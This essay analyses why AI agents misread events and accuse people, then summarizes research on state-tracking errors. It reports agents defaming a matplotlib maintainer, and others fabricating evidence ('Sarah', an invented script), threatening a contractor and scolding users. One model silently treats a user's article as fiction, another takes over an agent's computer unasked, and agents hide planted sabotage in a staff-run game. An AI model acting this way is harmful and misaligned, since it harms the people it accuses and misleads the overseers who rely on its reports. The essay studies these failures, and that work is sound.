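In March 2026, some agents in the Village actually did sabotage a project for nine days, at the staff's request. AI Digest's *Develop a turn-based RPG together while voting out Easter Egg saboteurs!* (2026) gives the rules. The agents had to build a role-playing game together, and each morning every agent privately rolled a die. Any agent that rolled a 1 was a saboteur for the day and had to slip references to eggs into the game's code. The others had to find these references and could vote a suspect off the team until the next day.

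Suspicion was part of the job, and much of it was wrong. Tekofsky, in *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, describes how DeepSeek-V3.2 became convinced that GPT-5 was a saboteur and claimed to see the word "EGG" in the blank spaces of one of its scripts. All the other agents voted with DeepSeek. GPT-5, which had been quiet because of technical problems, was never a saboteur. Tekofsky also notes that clumsy agents could look like guilty ones, and names Gemini 2.5 Pro among the clumsy because it fumbled its code reviews. (The agents' own records were not much help. A memory entry in AI Digest's *Gemini 3 Pro* has that agent rolling a 1 and being an innocent villager, which the rules did not allow.)

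Another Google model raised a false alarm over a pull request (a proposed change to shared code). AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* quotes the model's announcement of "CONFIRMED SABOTAGE". The next day, the model acknowledged that a misleading comparison of the old and new code had caused its mistake, and offered to restore the change it had closed.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also called innocent pull requests sabotage, but AI Digest's summary of its career doesn't say when. If it happened during those nine days, Gemini was playing the game as instructed and guessed badly, and it would be unfair to count this as a grievance. If it happened later, the game might have given it the idea, since an agent whose notes describe teammates hiding things in code has more reason than most to suspect the next strange change.

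Even then, the game would explain only part of what followed. Gemini was writing about "systemic hostility" before the game began, and no other player is known to have produced a manifesto. The week after the game also counts against a direct effect. The staff asked the agents to test the game they had built, and AI Digest's *Test your game to make it as fun and functional* (2026) describes Gemini reporting one fault after another that nobody else could reproduce. On the first day it declared that creating a character was "impossible", then told the team fourteen minutes later that the problem was confined to its own computer. An outdated copy of the game in its browser seems to have caused much of the trouble. According to the summary, Gemini complained of failures and paralysis that week, but not of saboteurs. Its memory entries from March to June, which are in the dataset, could show whether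 the idea of a saboteur stayed with it.

### The manifesto

By the middle of June, Gemini believed that an adversary was sabotaging its computer. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6, describes the week before the staff stepped in. Gemini was meant to be playing a text adventure based on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Instead, it played no games, recorded "systemic hostile attacks" on its computer 58 times, and kept repeating in the chat that "the watch is unbroken". It had also written the "Hostile Environment Manifesto", a log of what it called "irrefutable proof" of the adversary, which it wanted to publish through Hyphanet, a network designed to resist censorship. When it had trouble installing Hyphanet, it concluded that the adversary was blocking it.

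The adversary had no name or known motive. Gemini could blame it for any failure, including failures to expose it, so each misclick could count as another attack. At least one outside disruption was real. On June 22, Tekofsky acknowledged in a message to the agents that GitHub, where they stored their code, had banned some of their accounts, though it is not clear whether Gemini's was among them. An unexplained ban would be easy to read as hostile, although the Village's staff were already working on the problem.

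### June 22, 2026

Tekofsky asked all the other agents to spend the week helping Gemini, and gave them a link that let them see and control its computer. She told them to stay true to what they thought was "logical and real". Any comparison with 2025, when agents had often gone along with Gemini's reports, should take into account that this time they were explicitly told to use their own judgment.

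Fifteen agents turned up, and Gemini welcomed them as reinforcements against a "network blockade". It was already searching the web for a program to edit its firewall, which controls the network connections a computer accepts. When a more specific search produced results, Gemini announced that it had got past the blockade and that the adversary's filter must work by keywords. The successful search was fairly direct evidence that its connection worked, but Gemini took it as evidence of how the adversary operated.

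Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 were the first to suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro might be mistaken. Gemini 3.1 Pro took control of Gemini 2.5 Pro's computer without asking. Gemini 2.5 Pro then decided to dismantle the firewall because of the imaginary attack. This would have left the computer less protected, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 strongly advised it to stop. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried the language of therapy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 told it bluntly that the adversary did not exist, and Gemini 3.5 Flash suggested playing a game. Opus 4.8 noticed that they were all talking at once and proposed that they wait for an answer.

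Gemini answered that it would prove its case with Firestarter, an old firewall program. GPT-5.2 was willing to watch but refused to change any firewall rules, and Opus 4.8 asked Gemini not to use Firestarter. Gemini agreed that using it now would be "unscientific and potentially uncooperative".

Several agents had been urging it to run two simple tests before it changed anything. The first used curl, a command that fetches a page or file from the internet, and succeeded. The second simulated an installation with apt-get, the program that installs software on its computer, and finished without errors. The curl result was better evidence about the network, because the simulation only works out which components are needed and does not download them. GPT-5.4 had also found that Hyphanet's download page loaded normally.

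The only remaining evidence was the blocked connections that Firestarter displayed. These were incoming attempts on ports 22, 21 and 113, which are used for remote login, file transfer and an old identification service. Opus 4.6 explained that firewalls routinely block such attempts. The attempts were also irrelevant to the supposed blockade, because a download starts with an outgoing connection.

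Gemini wrote that the tests had "conclusively" disproved its "network blockade hypothesis" and that it was formally retracting its "hostile adversary" framework. It kept the slogan but now used it to mean that the watch had passed to the group.

Later in the session, after the retraction, several agents tried to type into Gemini's terminal at the same time, which garbled its commands and disrupted the installation. GPT-5.2 apologized for accidentally adding keystrokes, and Claude Opus 4.7 told everyone except one designated operator to stop. This time others really were interfering with Gemini's computer, but neither account of the day mentions Gemini accusing anyone. Gemini may have reacted differently because it knew who they were and why they were there.

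AI Village gives Gemini's recovery time as nine minutes, measured to when it gave up the belief. AI Digest gives about three hours, measured to when Gemini had Hyphanet running and had published pages on it, including one about its retraction called "A New Doctrine". The clock times in the summary fit both figures. Tekofsky's message is marked 16:00 and the tests 17:04, but the agents had probably been at work for only a few minutes of that time, because the Village normally opened at 10 a.m. Pacific time, or 17:00 if the summary uses universal time. The installer was running properly by 17:21 and Hyphanet was working by 17:36.

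### How long the retraction held

The staff checked Gemini's memory at the end of the day and again a week later, and the full correction was there both times. They also wrote in their post that Gemini was pursuing the Village's goals again but was no better at them, and that it now blamed everything on bugs instead of an adversary. But AI Digest wrote in its summary of Gemini's career that the retraction "didn't hold for long".

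Both accounts may be right. AI Village's archive dates the staff's post to July 3, so the staff could vouch for at most eleven days, while the career summary runs into late November. It is unclear from the summary when Gemini relapsed, or whether it again believed in an adversary or only went back to blaming its tools.

The first two weeks seem to have gone fairly well despite many technical problems. On June 24, Gemini's computer froze. AI Digest's *Beat the hardest game you can!* (2026) reports that Gemini posted the same distress message about a text-encoding error for most of the day, until GPT-5.2 passed the message on and an administrator came to help. AI Digest reports that the following week Gemini tried to build the game NetHack from its source code and met about a dozen errors, some of which GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 helped it investigate, but it had not succeeded by the end of the week.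 Neither summary mentions an adversary, although a frozen computer was a far better reason to suspect one than a misplaced click.

Later in the year, while writing a long web serial, Gemini announced that somebody had put out an "unauthorized" fake. The fake was Gemini's own work, and it withdrew the accusation. This incident was closer to the old pattern because, as with the misclicks a year earlier, Gemini alleged wrongdoing after failing to recognize something it had done itself.

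In November, Gemini twice misread the output of a command that lists its code repositories and panicked, thinking they had all disappeared. It also announced that it had permission to publish something, based on a message addressed to another agent, and admitted the error after reviewing the logs. According to the career summary, Gemini blames its tools before checking and backs down only when it sees the logs. But in its own notes from that month, Gemini attributed four failed code changes to its "initial overconfidence" and didn't mention hostility. And when a message suggested that its model might soon be withdrawn from service, it wrote a calm farewell and blamed nobody.

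## When do silence, a refusal or a correction get read as ill will?

Gemini 2.5 Pro blamed an adversary for misclicks and error messages that involved no other person. In other cases, a person had failed to answer, said no or pointed out a mistake. People have motives, so an agent dealing with them can misjudge both what happened and why.

### Half an hour without a reply

By August 2025, Andon Labs was running seven real vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. At one site, two agents handled daily operations and a third, running on Claude Sonnet 4, was their CEO. Andon Labs' staff paid refunds by hand. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) quotes some of what the CEO agent wrote one evening when customers wanted refunds and the staff had not answered.

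At 7:09 p.m. in the excerpt, task 442 was marked "blocked" and more than thirty minutes had passed without a response. The agent seems to have had these facts right, but half an hour without an answer in the early evening shows only that nobody has answered yet. The agent recorded the lack of a response as "VERIFIED permanent", called the situation an "EMPIRE NUCLEAR PAYMENT APOCALYPSE CRISIS" and wrote that its customer operations were "annihilated". It had taken the status of one task and applied it to payments, customers and the survival of the business in turn.

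The agent said almost nothing about motives. In the printed excerpt, it describes everything as ruined but blames nobody. Andon Labs shortened some of its examples and describes this trace as one of many like it, so the agent may have blamed someone elsewhere. On this evidence, though, it made a state-tracking error and described the result in violent language, but had no grievance. The simulated agent that wrote to the FBI had also complained of getting no response, and it accused nobody until it noticed the fee.

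The CEO agent reacted mainly by writing many more notes and tasks in the same style, which Andon Labs calls practically meaningless. They could not bring a refund closer or tell the agent anything new, but they gave it more of its own alarming text to read. According to Andon Labs, this kind of language seems to grow as models talk to themselves and to each other, and in extreme cases the urgency becomes so strong that agents stop using their tools efficiently.

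The agent's vocabulary is a poor guide to how bad it thought things were, because it used much the same words for good news. When a customer suggested selling gym membership cards, the CEO agent predicted an "EMPIRE TRANSFORMATION" from $500 a month. In another episode, an agent on the same model had a real emergency after offering everything for $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. By its own count, it owed customers goods worth about $493,345 against $40 in revenue. After someone asked whether the offer made financial sense, the agent sent Andon Labs an "URGENT FINANCIAL ALERT", asked whether to revise the orders, and eventually cancelled them. It handled this better than the late refund, though the situation was far worse, perhaps partly because somebody was talking to it.

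Andon Labs also checked whether agents acted on their talk of empires and nuclear authority, and found none seeking power in that way. None refused maintenance or a shutdown. The automatic monitors checked only short stretches of messages at a time and could have missed a slow plan, but staff also read most customer conversations and later checked longer stretches of the record. A person also had to approve every purchase, so an attempt to spend money on a drastic scheme would probably have been noticed.

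### A closed pull request

In February 2026, the agent MJ Rathbun got an answer and a reason for it. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program for running agents on one's own computer that had come out only weeks earlier. It found an entry in matplotlib's public issue list that proposed replacing one function with a faster equivalent. It wrote a script to check where the change was safe, found three places and submitted the code, reporting that the change cut the running time by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. Shambaugh, who had run the benchmarks himself when he wrote the issue, closed the request with a comment that the issue was for human contributors.

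The agent logged what it did next in a second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), and put the total time at two hours. It looked up Shambaugh's record, counted at least seven accepted performance improvements, and noted that matplotlib had accepted his 25% speedup but closed the agent's 36% one. Under the heading "Counterattack", it listed writing a "scathing" post about him, publishing it and linking to it in a comment on the closed request. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reports that the agent told Shambaugh in that comment that his "prejudice" was hurting matplotlib.

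The log ends with next steps that include considering an appeal to matplotlib's other maintainers. An appeal would have taken one comment, but the agent was considering it only after attacking a volunteer by name.

Rathbun also lists the technical obstacles it met in those two hours. It could not find its GitHub command and had to type out the full path. It got the address of its own post wrong and had to delete a comment and write it again. It was also unsure which folder its posts belonged in. These problems got in its way as the refusal did, but it worked around them and blamed nobody. The obvious difference is that the refusal came from a person, but this does not explain every case, since Gemini 2.5 Pro saw an enemy behind technical faults like these.

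The agent later published an apology, but Shambaugh notes that the attack stayed online. Willison found the agent still submitting code to a number of other projects and blogging about it.

### Whose grievance was it?

The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack and told Shambaugh that the agent was a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told it to find bugs, submit fixes and keep a blog, and otherwise sent it short messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". By this account, the operator neither ordered the attack nor read it before the agent published it. When the agent reported that people were reacting badly, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology: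 "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

The operator also shared the agent's SOUL.md, a plain-English file that defines an OpenClaw agent's identity and that the agent reads each time it starts up. The file describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down when it is right, and not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it. An agent that has just read that last instruction could readily describe a maintainer who says no as a bully. But the file also includes the line "Don't be an asshole", and Shambaugh found in it none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training. A person may not have written the line about standing down, since the agent could edit the file and the operator does not know when that line appeared.

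Shambaugh thinks it 75% likely that the agent acted on its own. He gives 20% to the possibility that the operator ordered the attack or foresaw and approved it, and 5% to a person posing as an agent. The agent published two researched posts of about a thousand words each, faster than anyone could have done it by hand. This is good evidence against an impostor who wrote everything, but much weaker evidence against an operator who typed a one-line instruction. Willison points out how easy it is to prompt an agent into such behavior.

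The activity data also leave open whether the operator intervened. Shambaugh found that the account was active day and night for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours in. No person works like that, but the operator could have messaged the agent at any point, and only the agent's GitHub activity is public. The agent later wrote that its operator's guidance against arguing came after the incident, which fits the operator's account. But in the same exchange it said that it had deployed itself, and Shambaugh advises against putting much weight on the comment.

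If his odds are about right, there is up to a one-in-four chance that a person held the grievance and the agent only wrote it up.

### Did the agent misread the refusal?

Suppose the agent did act on its own. Shambaugh had told it why he closed the request, and its log correctly records that he did so without a technical review, because of who had submitted the code.

Shambaugh estimates that a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally when people had gone straight to the agent's blog without reading his account or the full discussion. As one of his readers objected, a human beginner might well have been annoyed too, since the maintainers later decided that the speedup was too fragile and too dependent on the machine to be worthwhile. They would not have merged the code whoever had written it. The agent's claim that Shambaugh had blocked a valid contribution was therefore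 doubtful as well, although neither he nor the agent knew that at the time.

The accusation of ego and insecurity is different because it is a claim about Shambaugh, and the agent supported it only by comparing the two speedups. That comparison doesn't support the accusation, because speed wasn't the main purpose of the issue. Shambaugh had discovered the improvement himself, and he spent longer preparing the issue than he would have spent making the change, so that a newcomer could learn how to contribute. A maintainer who was anxious about being outdone could have made the change and taken the credit.

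The agent could have found out some of this, but the official rules didn't cover all of it. A 2025 version of Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* allows generative AI as an aid if contributors fully understand their changes and can explain them. It describes "good first issues" as particularly suited to new contributors but does not reserve them for humans. That restriction appeared in the issue's discussion. Shambaugh told the agent in his GitHub reply that its first response should have been a comment asking for an explanation.

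The agent understood the refusal but misread Shambaugh's reasons for it, so checking the state of the request again would not have helped. It needed to ask him about his reasons or leave them out of its complaint. It could have written a forceful post against the rule without mentioning his character.

### The employee who did not exist

On March 31, 2025, Claudius, the agent in Anthropic's office shop, invented a conversation with "Sarah". When a real employee of Andon Labs, the contractor that sent people to fill its fridge for an hourly fee, corrected it, Claudius threatened to find other restocking services, which would have meant dropping the firm. Claudius's instructions, which Anthropic published, had introduced the staff as "the kind humans at Andon Labs".

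Claudius's account of the conversation contradicted what the employee had said about Sarah. Claudius could have searched its messages for anything from her. Instead it stood by its story, and the correction led it to invent more evidence. During the exchanges that night, it claimed to have signed the contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in the cartoon *The Simpsons*. Anthropic does not quote it accusing anyone of lying, so we can only guess what it believed about the firm's motives from its irritation and the threat.

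The next morning, Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders in a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees replied that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry anything. This time the agent became alarmed and tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team, but there is no report that it became hostile towards the people who had corrected it. Then it noticed that it was April 1. Its notes describe a meeting with security, which also never took place, where it learned that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. It gave the baffled employees this explanation and went back to work. Claudius had recovered through another false belief, which also attributed the trouble to other people, but as a prank. Anthropic says it is not entirely clear why the episode occurred or how the agent recovered.

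Anthropic compares the agent's quick suspicion to its own researchers' finding that models can be too righteous and over-eager, in ways that could put legitimate businesses at risk. But an agent in a shop needs some suspicion. Andon Labs reports that on most days several people tried to trick its agents at each site. Some copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent, which could see only the name, to resell MacBooks for $5 each. Nothing suggests that the person who corrected Claudius was an impostor, but people could easily defraud an agent that accepted every correction.

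Most corrections don't provoke a quarrel like Gemini 2.5 Pro's with the AI Village staff. Andon Labs found that its agents usually apologized for false information and corrected it once someone objected. Even an agent that defends a false claim may show no hostility. One that ran on GPT-5 claimed to have a script that filled an Amazon shopping cart. When a staff member doubted this, it made up the script's name, a list of its inputs and a fifteen-minute expiry time for its links. He accused it of lying and mentioned that Andon Labs might replace its model or shut it down for good. The agent thanked him for flagging the problem and offered to stop using the script. Like Claudius, it had defended one invention with others, but it didn't complain about him, though it had more reason than Claudius to feel threatened.

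### Disagreements about the year

A chatbot can go from a false belief to an accusation within one conversation. In February 2023, someone asked Microsoft's new Bing chatbot where the second *Avatar* film was showing, and it answered that the film was not out yet. Fortune (2023) reports that it correctly gave the date as February 12, 2023, then said this was before the film's release date of December 16, 2022. Soon it said it was "very confident" that the year was 2022. The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* adds that it could still give the right date when asked directly, so it had the information it needed.

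The user objected that a phone calendar showed 2023. At first the chatbot blamed the phone, saying it might be faulty, set to the wrong date or infected with a virus. These explanations were wrong, but they didn't accuse the user of ill will. Then, although the user had only continued to disagree, the chatbot began to scold them. Upworthy quotes it complaining of "bad intentions" and of attempts to deceive, confuse and annoy it. It finished by demanding an apology.

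Google's Gemini 3 made an error about the year that was easier to explain. Its training data ended in 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was testing it without internet access. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* reproduces Karpathy's account from November 2025. The model kept denying that it was 2025 and made up reasons why he must be tricking it. When he showed it articles and images, it accused him of making them with AI and pointed out "dead giveaways" in genuine Wikipedia entries.

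Some doubt was reasonable, because people can fake a web page and the model had no other way to learn the date. Models also need to guard against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads. One commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* wonders whether training against this has made Gemini too distrustful of surprising information. But Gemini 3 went from doubting the evidence to being sure that Karpathy had forged it, and after that nothing he provided could persuade it. Karpathy then realized he had forgotten to turn on its search tool. Once he turned it on, the model searched for itself and accepted that he was right. Digital Watch adds that it apologized.

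The search results may have worked because they did not come from the person under suspicion. Search results do not always work, however. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* also mentions a user of the coding tool Cursor who, in a substantial fraction of sessions, saw Gemini doubt that it was November 2025 and sometimes doubt its search results too.

Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, encountered the same belief without an accusation. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, she describes asking the model to edit a nonfiction article about recent events. Its instructions gave the date as November 18, 2025, but in its displayed reasoning it decided to treat her article as "purely fictional". Blair had not argued with it about the date, so it had no objection to explain away. It returned the edits without mentioning its decision, and she could not have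 learned of it from the edits alone.

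## Why do agents lose track of what has happened, and why do they rarely check?

Most of the accusations described so far began with a mistake about something mundane, such as whether a parcel had arrived, whether a business was still open or where a click had landed. The agent could usually have corrected the mistake with one well-chosen check. Agents make such mistakes in several ways, few of which require a long run or an unusual model.

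### An attempt recorded as a result

An agent writes its own instructions, so its history always shows what it tried to do. The reply shows whether the attempt worked, but it is easier to miss. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent had administrator access to the company chat. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. It had meant to ask Alex, and from then on it acted as if it had. It accused nobody, but its mistake was much like that of the vending machine agents.

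*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) examines when such a belief forms, using 100 cases from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, in which an agent's reasoning ignored what it had just observed. It measured the agent's belief about a relevant fact before an action, after the action but before the simulation's reply, and after the reply. The agents already held a strong, incorrect belief before the reply came. The reply moved them slightly towards the truth, but not enough to change their minds, and they planned the next step on the old belief. The study deliberately selected cases of neglect, so it doesn't show how often agents do this, but it does suggest that an agent can settle on an outcome as soon as it acts.

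*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives everyday examples of the same mistake. In one, a command fails because the agent lacks permission, but the agent misses the error and issues further commands that depend on the first. In another, an agent on a slow website assumes that Mark Johnson's profile has loaded while the screen still shows someone else's.

Sometimes agents report work they never attempted. In 25 of the 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, the failure began when an agent claimed to have a fact or search result it had never obtained, or to have made a check it had never made. Claudius's conversation with "Sarah" would fit this pattern.

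### Time that passes between observations

A stock count from Monday looks the same in an agent's history on Wednesday, so the agent has no sign that it is two days old unless something in the text marks the time. Claude 3.5 Haiku saw an empty storage room once, relied on that old observation, and kept believing that its order had never come.

In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models account for elapsed time. They used 1,864 conversations, most of them written by GPT-4o from hand-made examples, in which an agent looks something up and the user later asks a question that the old result could answer. The topics ranged from stock prices to published regulations. Each conversation had three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. For each version, at least five people chose whether the agent should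 look again or simply answer. The researchers kept the 3,016 versions on which people had a clear preference.

They scored each model by averaging two rates:

score = ½ × (share of "look again" cases in which it looked + share of "just answer" cases in which it answered)

A model that always looks again scores 50%, as does one that never looks again. Without timestamps, the best of the 18 models scored just over 55%. With the time printed on every message, none scored above 65%. Adding timestamps made most models look things up more often in general, including when people thought it pointless.

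The models also looked things up more often in longer conversations, which suggests that they used the number of turns to roughly estimate how much time had passed. That works badly for an agent that can skip to the next morning with a single tool call. The Qwen3 models mentioned a timestamp in their written reasoning in at most about 3% of cases, although earlier research had found that models can reason well about time when explicitly asked about it. Bing's chatbot similarly gave the right date but still insisted that a film from the previous December was not out yet.

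These models date from 2025 or earlier, and they were judged by what people preferred, which doesn't always match whether the information had changed. Newer agents still have some trouble with timing. *Words to World* (2026) includes 15 tasks with timing requirements in simulated physical settings. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 5, met all the timing requirements in 10 of the tasks, and OpenAI's Codex did so in 8 with either of two recent models. Opus 5 did worse in two other agent programs, and in one of them the agent sometimes never set up the actions it was supposed to take later.

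What should an agent believe while it waits? *Engagement Process* (2026), a theoretical paper, defines its belief as

b_t(s) = P(s_t = s | h_t, t),

the probability that the world is in state s at time t, given the history h_t and the time itself. Because time appears separately, the belief can change even when no message arrives. The absence of a message can also be evidence, if the event in question would normally have produced one.

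The late delivery shows how much this matters. Suppose that by noon on the due date there is an even chance that the goods have come, and that the storage email follows promptly nine times out of ten. There is no email. The chance that the goods are there is now

(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.09, or 9%.

The numbers are invented, but the vending machine agents did get an email when goods reached storage. An agent that had no such email on the morning of the due date had good reason to think the goods were still on the way.

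Facts that were true when the agent recorded them can also expire. *ERRAND* (2026) models a stored fact as something that switches between true and false at random, each way at its own average rate. If q is the probability that the fact no longer holds, then after a further time Δ without an observation

q(t + Δ) = q∞ + (q(t) − q∞)e^(−κΔ),

where q∞ is the long-run value and κ is the sum of the two rates. With both rates at 0.02 per step, q∞ is 0.5. A fact that the agent has just confirmed has a 32% chance of being out of date after 25 steps, and a 49% chance after 100.

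An agent can check a fact on purpose, which *ERRAND* calls an errand, or incidentally, through its ordinary work. Collecting cash from a vending machine, for example, confirms that the machine is still there. Facts that the agent's work doesn't involve get no incidental check, and a false belief can lead the agent to stop the work that would have provided one. The agent that thought it had closed its business stopped stocking the machine and collecting money, although this work might have shown it that the business was open.

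### Old text that drops out

When an agent's history no longer fits in its context window, the program running the agent has to shorten it. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* gives the example of an agent that must change the permissions on some files. Early messages list who owns which files, but they are gone by the time the agent needs this information.

Backlund and Petersson tested whether forgetting also explains the vending machine failures. They ran GPT-4o mini five times each with histories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. The agents with more history did worse, although the longest history should have helped most if forgetting were the main problem. They used their note-taking tools about as much as the others did.

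This evidence comes from one small model with five runs per setting, in a test where results vary widely. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of forgetting, because a longer history gives an agent more facts to work from but also more old text to search and more of its own mistakes to reread.

Backlund and Petersson then compared the day each model's memory filled up with the day the model stopped selling, averaging both over five runs.

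| Model | Sales stopped (day) | Memory full (day) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 |

The correlation is 0.167, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. Backlund and Petersson conclude that the growing length of the input cannot be the whole explanation.

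With only nine models, the 95% confidence interval for this correlation runs from about −0.56 to 0.75, so the data fit a fairly strong relation in either direction. The result also depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling long before its memory was full. Without it, the correlation is 0.81. Even that would not show that a full memory ends sales, because both columns count simulated days and so depend on how quickly an agent moves through them.

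Haiku stopped selling an average of 24 days before its memory filled, so lost text cannot explain its typical failure. Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after it began to lose old text. These results make it reasonable to conclude that a full memory isn't the whole explanation, but the correlation adds little support for that conclusion.

Notes only help an agent that reads them. Sonnet wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day, covering its sales, its stock and whether the day had been good, and never opened it again. Backlund and Petersson point out that writing the summaries may still have helped it think. In the AI Village, where the program loads each agent's notes automatically, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the opposite problem and kept rereading its list of bugs.

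Agents also lose track in runs too short to overflow their context window. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, examined 142 tasks that three OpenAI models had failed, with each task limited to 20 turns and 20,000 tokens. In the file tasks, agents sometimes forgot which folder they were in and ran commands in the wrong place. This accounted for 23% of the file-task failures with GPT-4.1, 29% with GPT-4.1 mini and 10% with o3. The samples are small, and GPT-4.1's 23% is only three tasks.

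Song and colleagues suspect that excess information is partly to blame. When a model failed at a simple operation, such as computing an average, they gave it only the information it needed, and it then got the answer right consistently. They did not report the same test for agents that had lost track of where they were in a task. But *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* describes agents overlooking text that is still in their context window. In one example, an agent deletes a system file even though the instruction not to touch such files is still there.

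### The agent's own mistakes read back as evidence

An agent may be more likely to take a wrong step if some of its earlier steps were wrong. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured this in agents that were fixing software or carrying out tasks in a computer terminal. The table gives the chance that a step was wrong, depending on the step before it.

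| | After a correct step | After a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% |

Part of this difference must come from the tasks, because a hard stretch of work produces several errors in a row whether or not the agent reads the earlier ones. An experiment that separates the effect of task difficulty from the effect of reading earlier errors has to change the history while keeping the task the same.

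In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave a model a dictionary that assigned a number to each of several five-letter words. On every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, and tested the model at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model had added the right number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong.

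With a fully correct history, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose. The history was always the same length, so length cannot explain the decline. Larger models coped better with length but were still vulnerable to their own errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will tend to follow a text full of mistakes with another mistake.

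The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering. Their accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. This is encouraging, but the task made it easy to start afresh because every turn included the dictionary. An agent that reads "business closed" in its own history has no such reference, so it has to look outside that history to find out whether the statement is true.

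In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 8 reasoning tasks and found that performance dropped by 10–20% when the context contained failed attempts. The models' new errors were similar in structure to the earlier ones. The effect persisted when a model had outside feedback, and even when it had successfully checked the earlier attempt itself. An agent can therefore recognize a mistake and still be influenced by it, which may partly explain why Gemini kept reporting bugs after several corrections.

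*Pigeonholing* (2026) examines how a model's own mistakes affect its performance on problems it normally gets right. For each of a set of spatial puzzles, the researchers compared a model's accuracy on a clean start with its accuracy after two wrong answers of its own. The correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.13 for GPT-4.1, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the wrong answers had lowered every score a little, the correlation would have been strong. A low correlation means that a model's accuracy on a puzzle from a clean start was a poor predictor of its accuracy after the wrong answers. The correlations do not show how far accuracy fell.

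In a longer task, the early mistake may be a wrong theory. In *UltraHorizon*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had agents experiment to work out hidden rules, such as how each letter on a grid affected their score. They found that agents often became stuck on an early assumption, a failure they call in-context locking. They also report that GLM-4.5's choice of words became more predictable as a run went on, but this is weak evidence by itself, since an agent that has found the right rule should also become more certain. The researchers' reading of the traces by hand provides better evidence.

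### Replies that say what failed but not why

The helper that could not stock the vending machine correctly reported that the goods were not available, but it did not say why. The goods might have been late, the agent might have used the wrong name for them, or the storage system might have been broken. The agent had to work out the reason itself, and if it believed the goods had already arrived, it could not reach the right explanation, which was that they were late.

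Sometimes the reply does not make clear whether anything failed. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) builds this uncertainty into its tasks. A hidden setting decides whether an operation has taken effect, and the agent sees only what its tools return. For example, an agent might try to book a hotel room and receive the message "request timed out". The booking may or may not exist. If the agent takes the message as a refusal and books again, it may later find two charges for what it remembers as one booking, and the hotel will seem to have overcharged it. It could avoid this by checking the list of bookings before trying again.

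A tool can also leave out information without giving an error message. In the medical tasks that Song and colleagues studied, a tool returned only part of a patient's records by default, and the agents often carried on without realizing that records were missing. Failure to gather all the necessary data accounted for at least 90% of the medical failures with each of the three models. GPT-4.1 had ten such failures, which disappeared when the researchers changed the tools to show more of what the agent was missing. This is good evidence that the incomplete replies had caused them.

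Rahman and colleagues think such feedback largely explains the difference between software agents and computer-use agents. Software agents failed to notice their first mistake in 76% of cases, yet they solved the task 72% of the time. A failing test or an error report with a line number often showed them what to fix. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19% of their tasks. The tasks may also have differed in difficulty, so feedback may not explain the whole gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked this kind of feedback when it misclicked, because nothing in its screenshots marked a click as a miss.

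### Evidence that no agent used

Agents often have the information that would correct them. Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, mostly on questions that require web searches or calculation. In 68 of the runs (72%), something in the trace contradicted the error before the run failed. In 32 of those, the contradiction was already there when the agent made the error.

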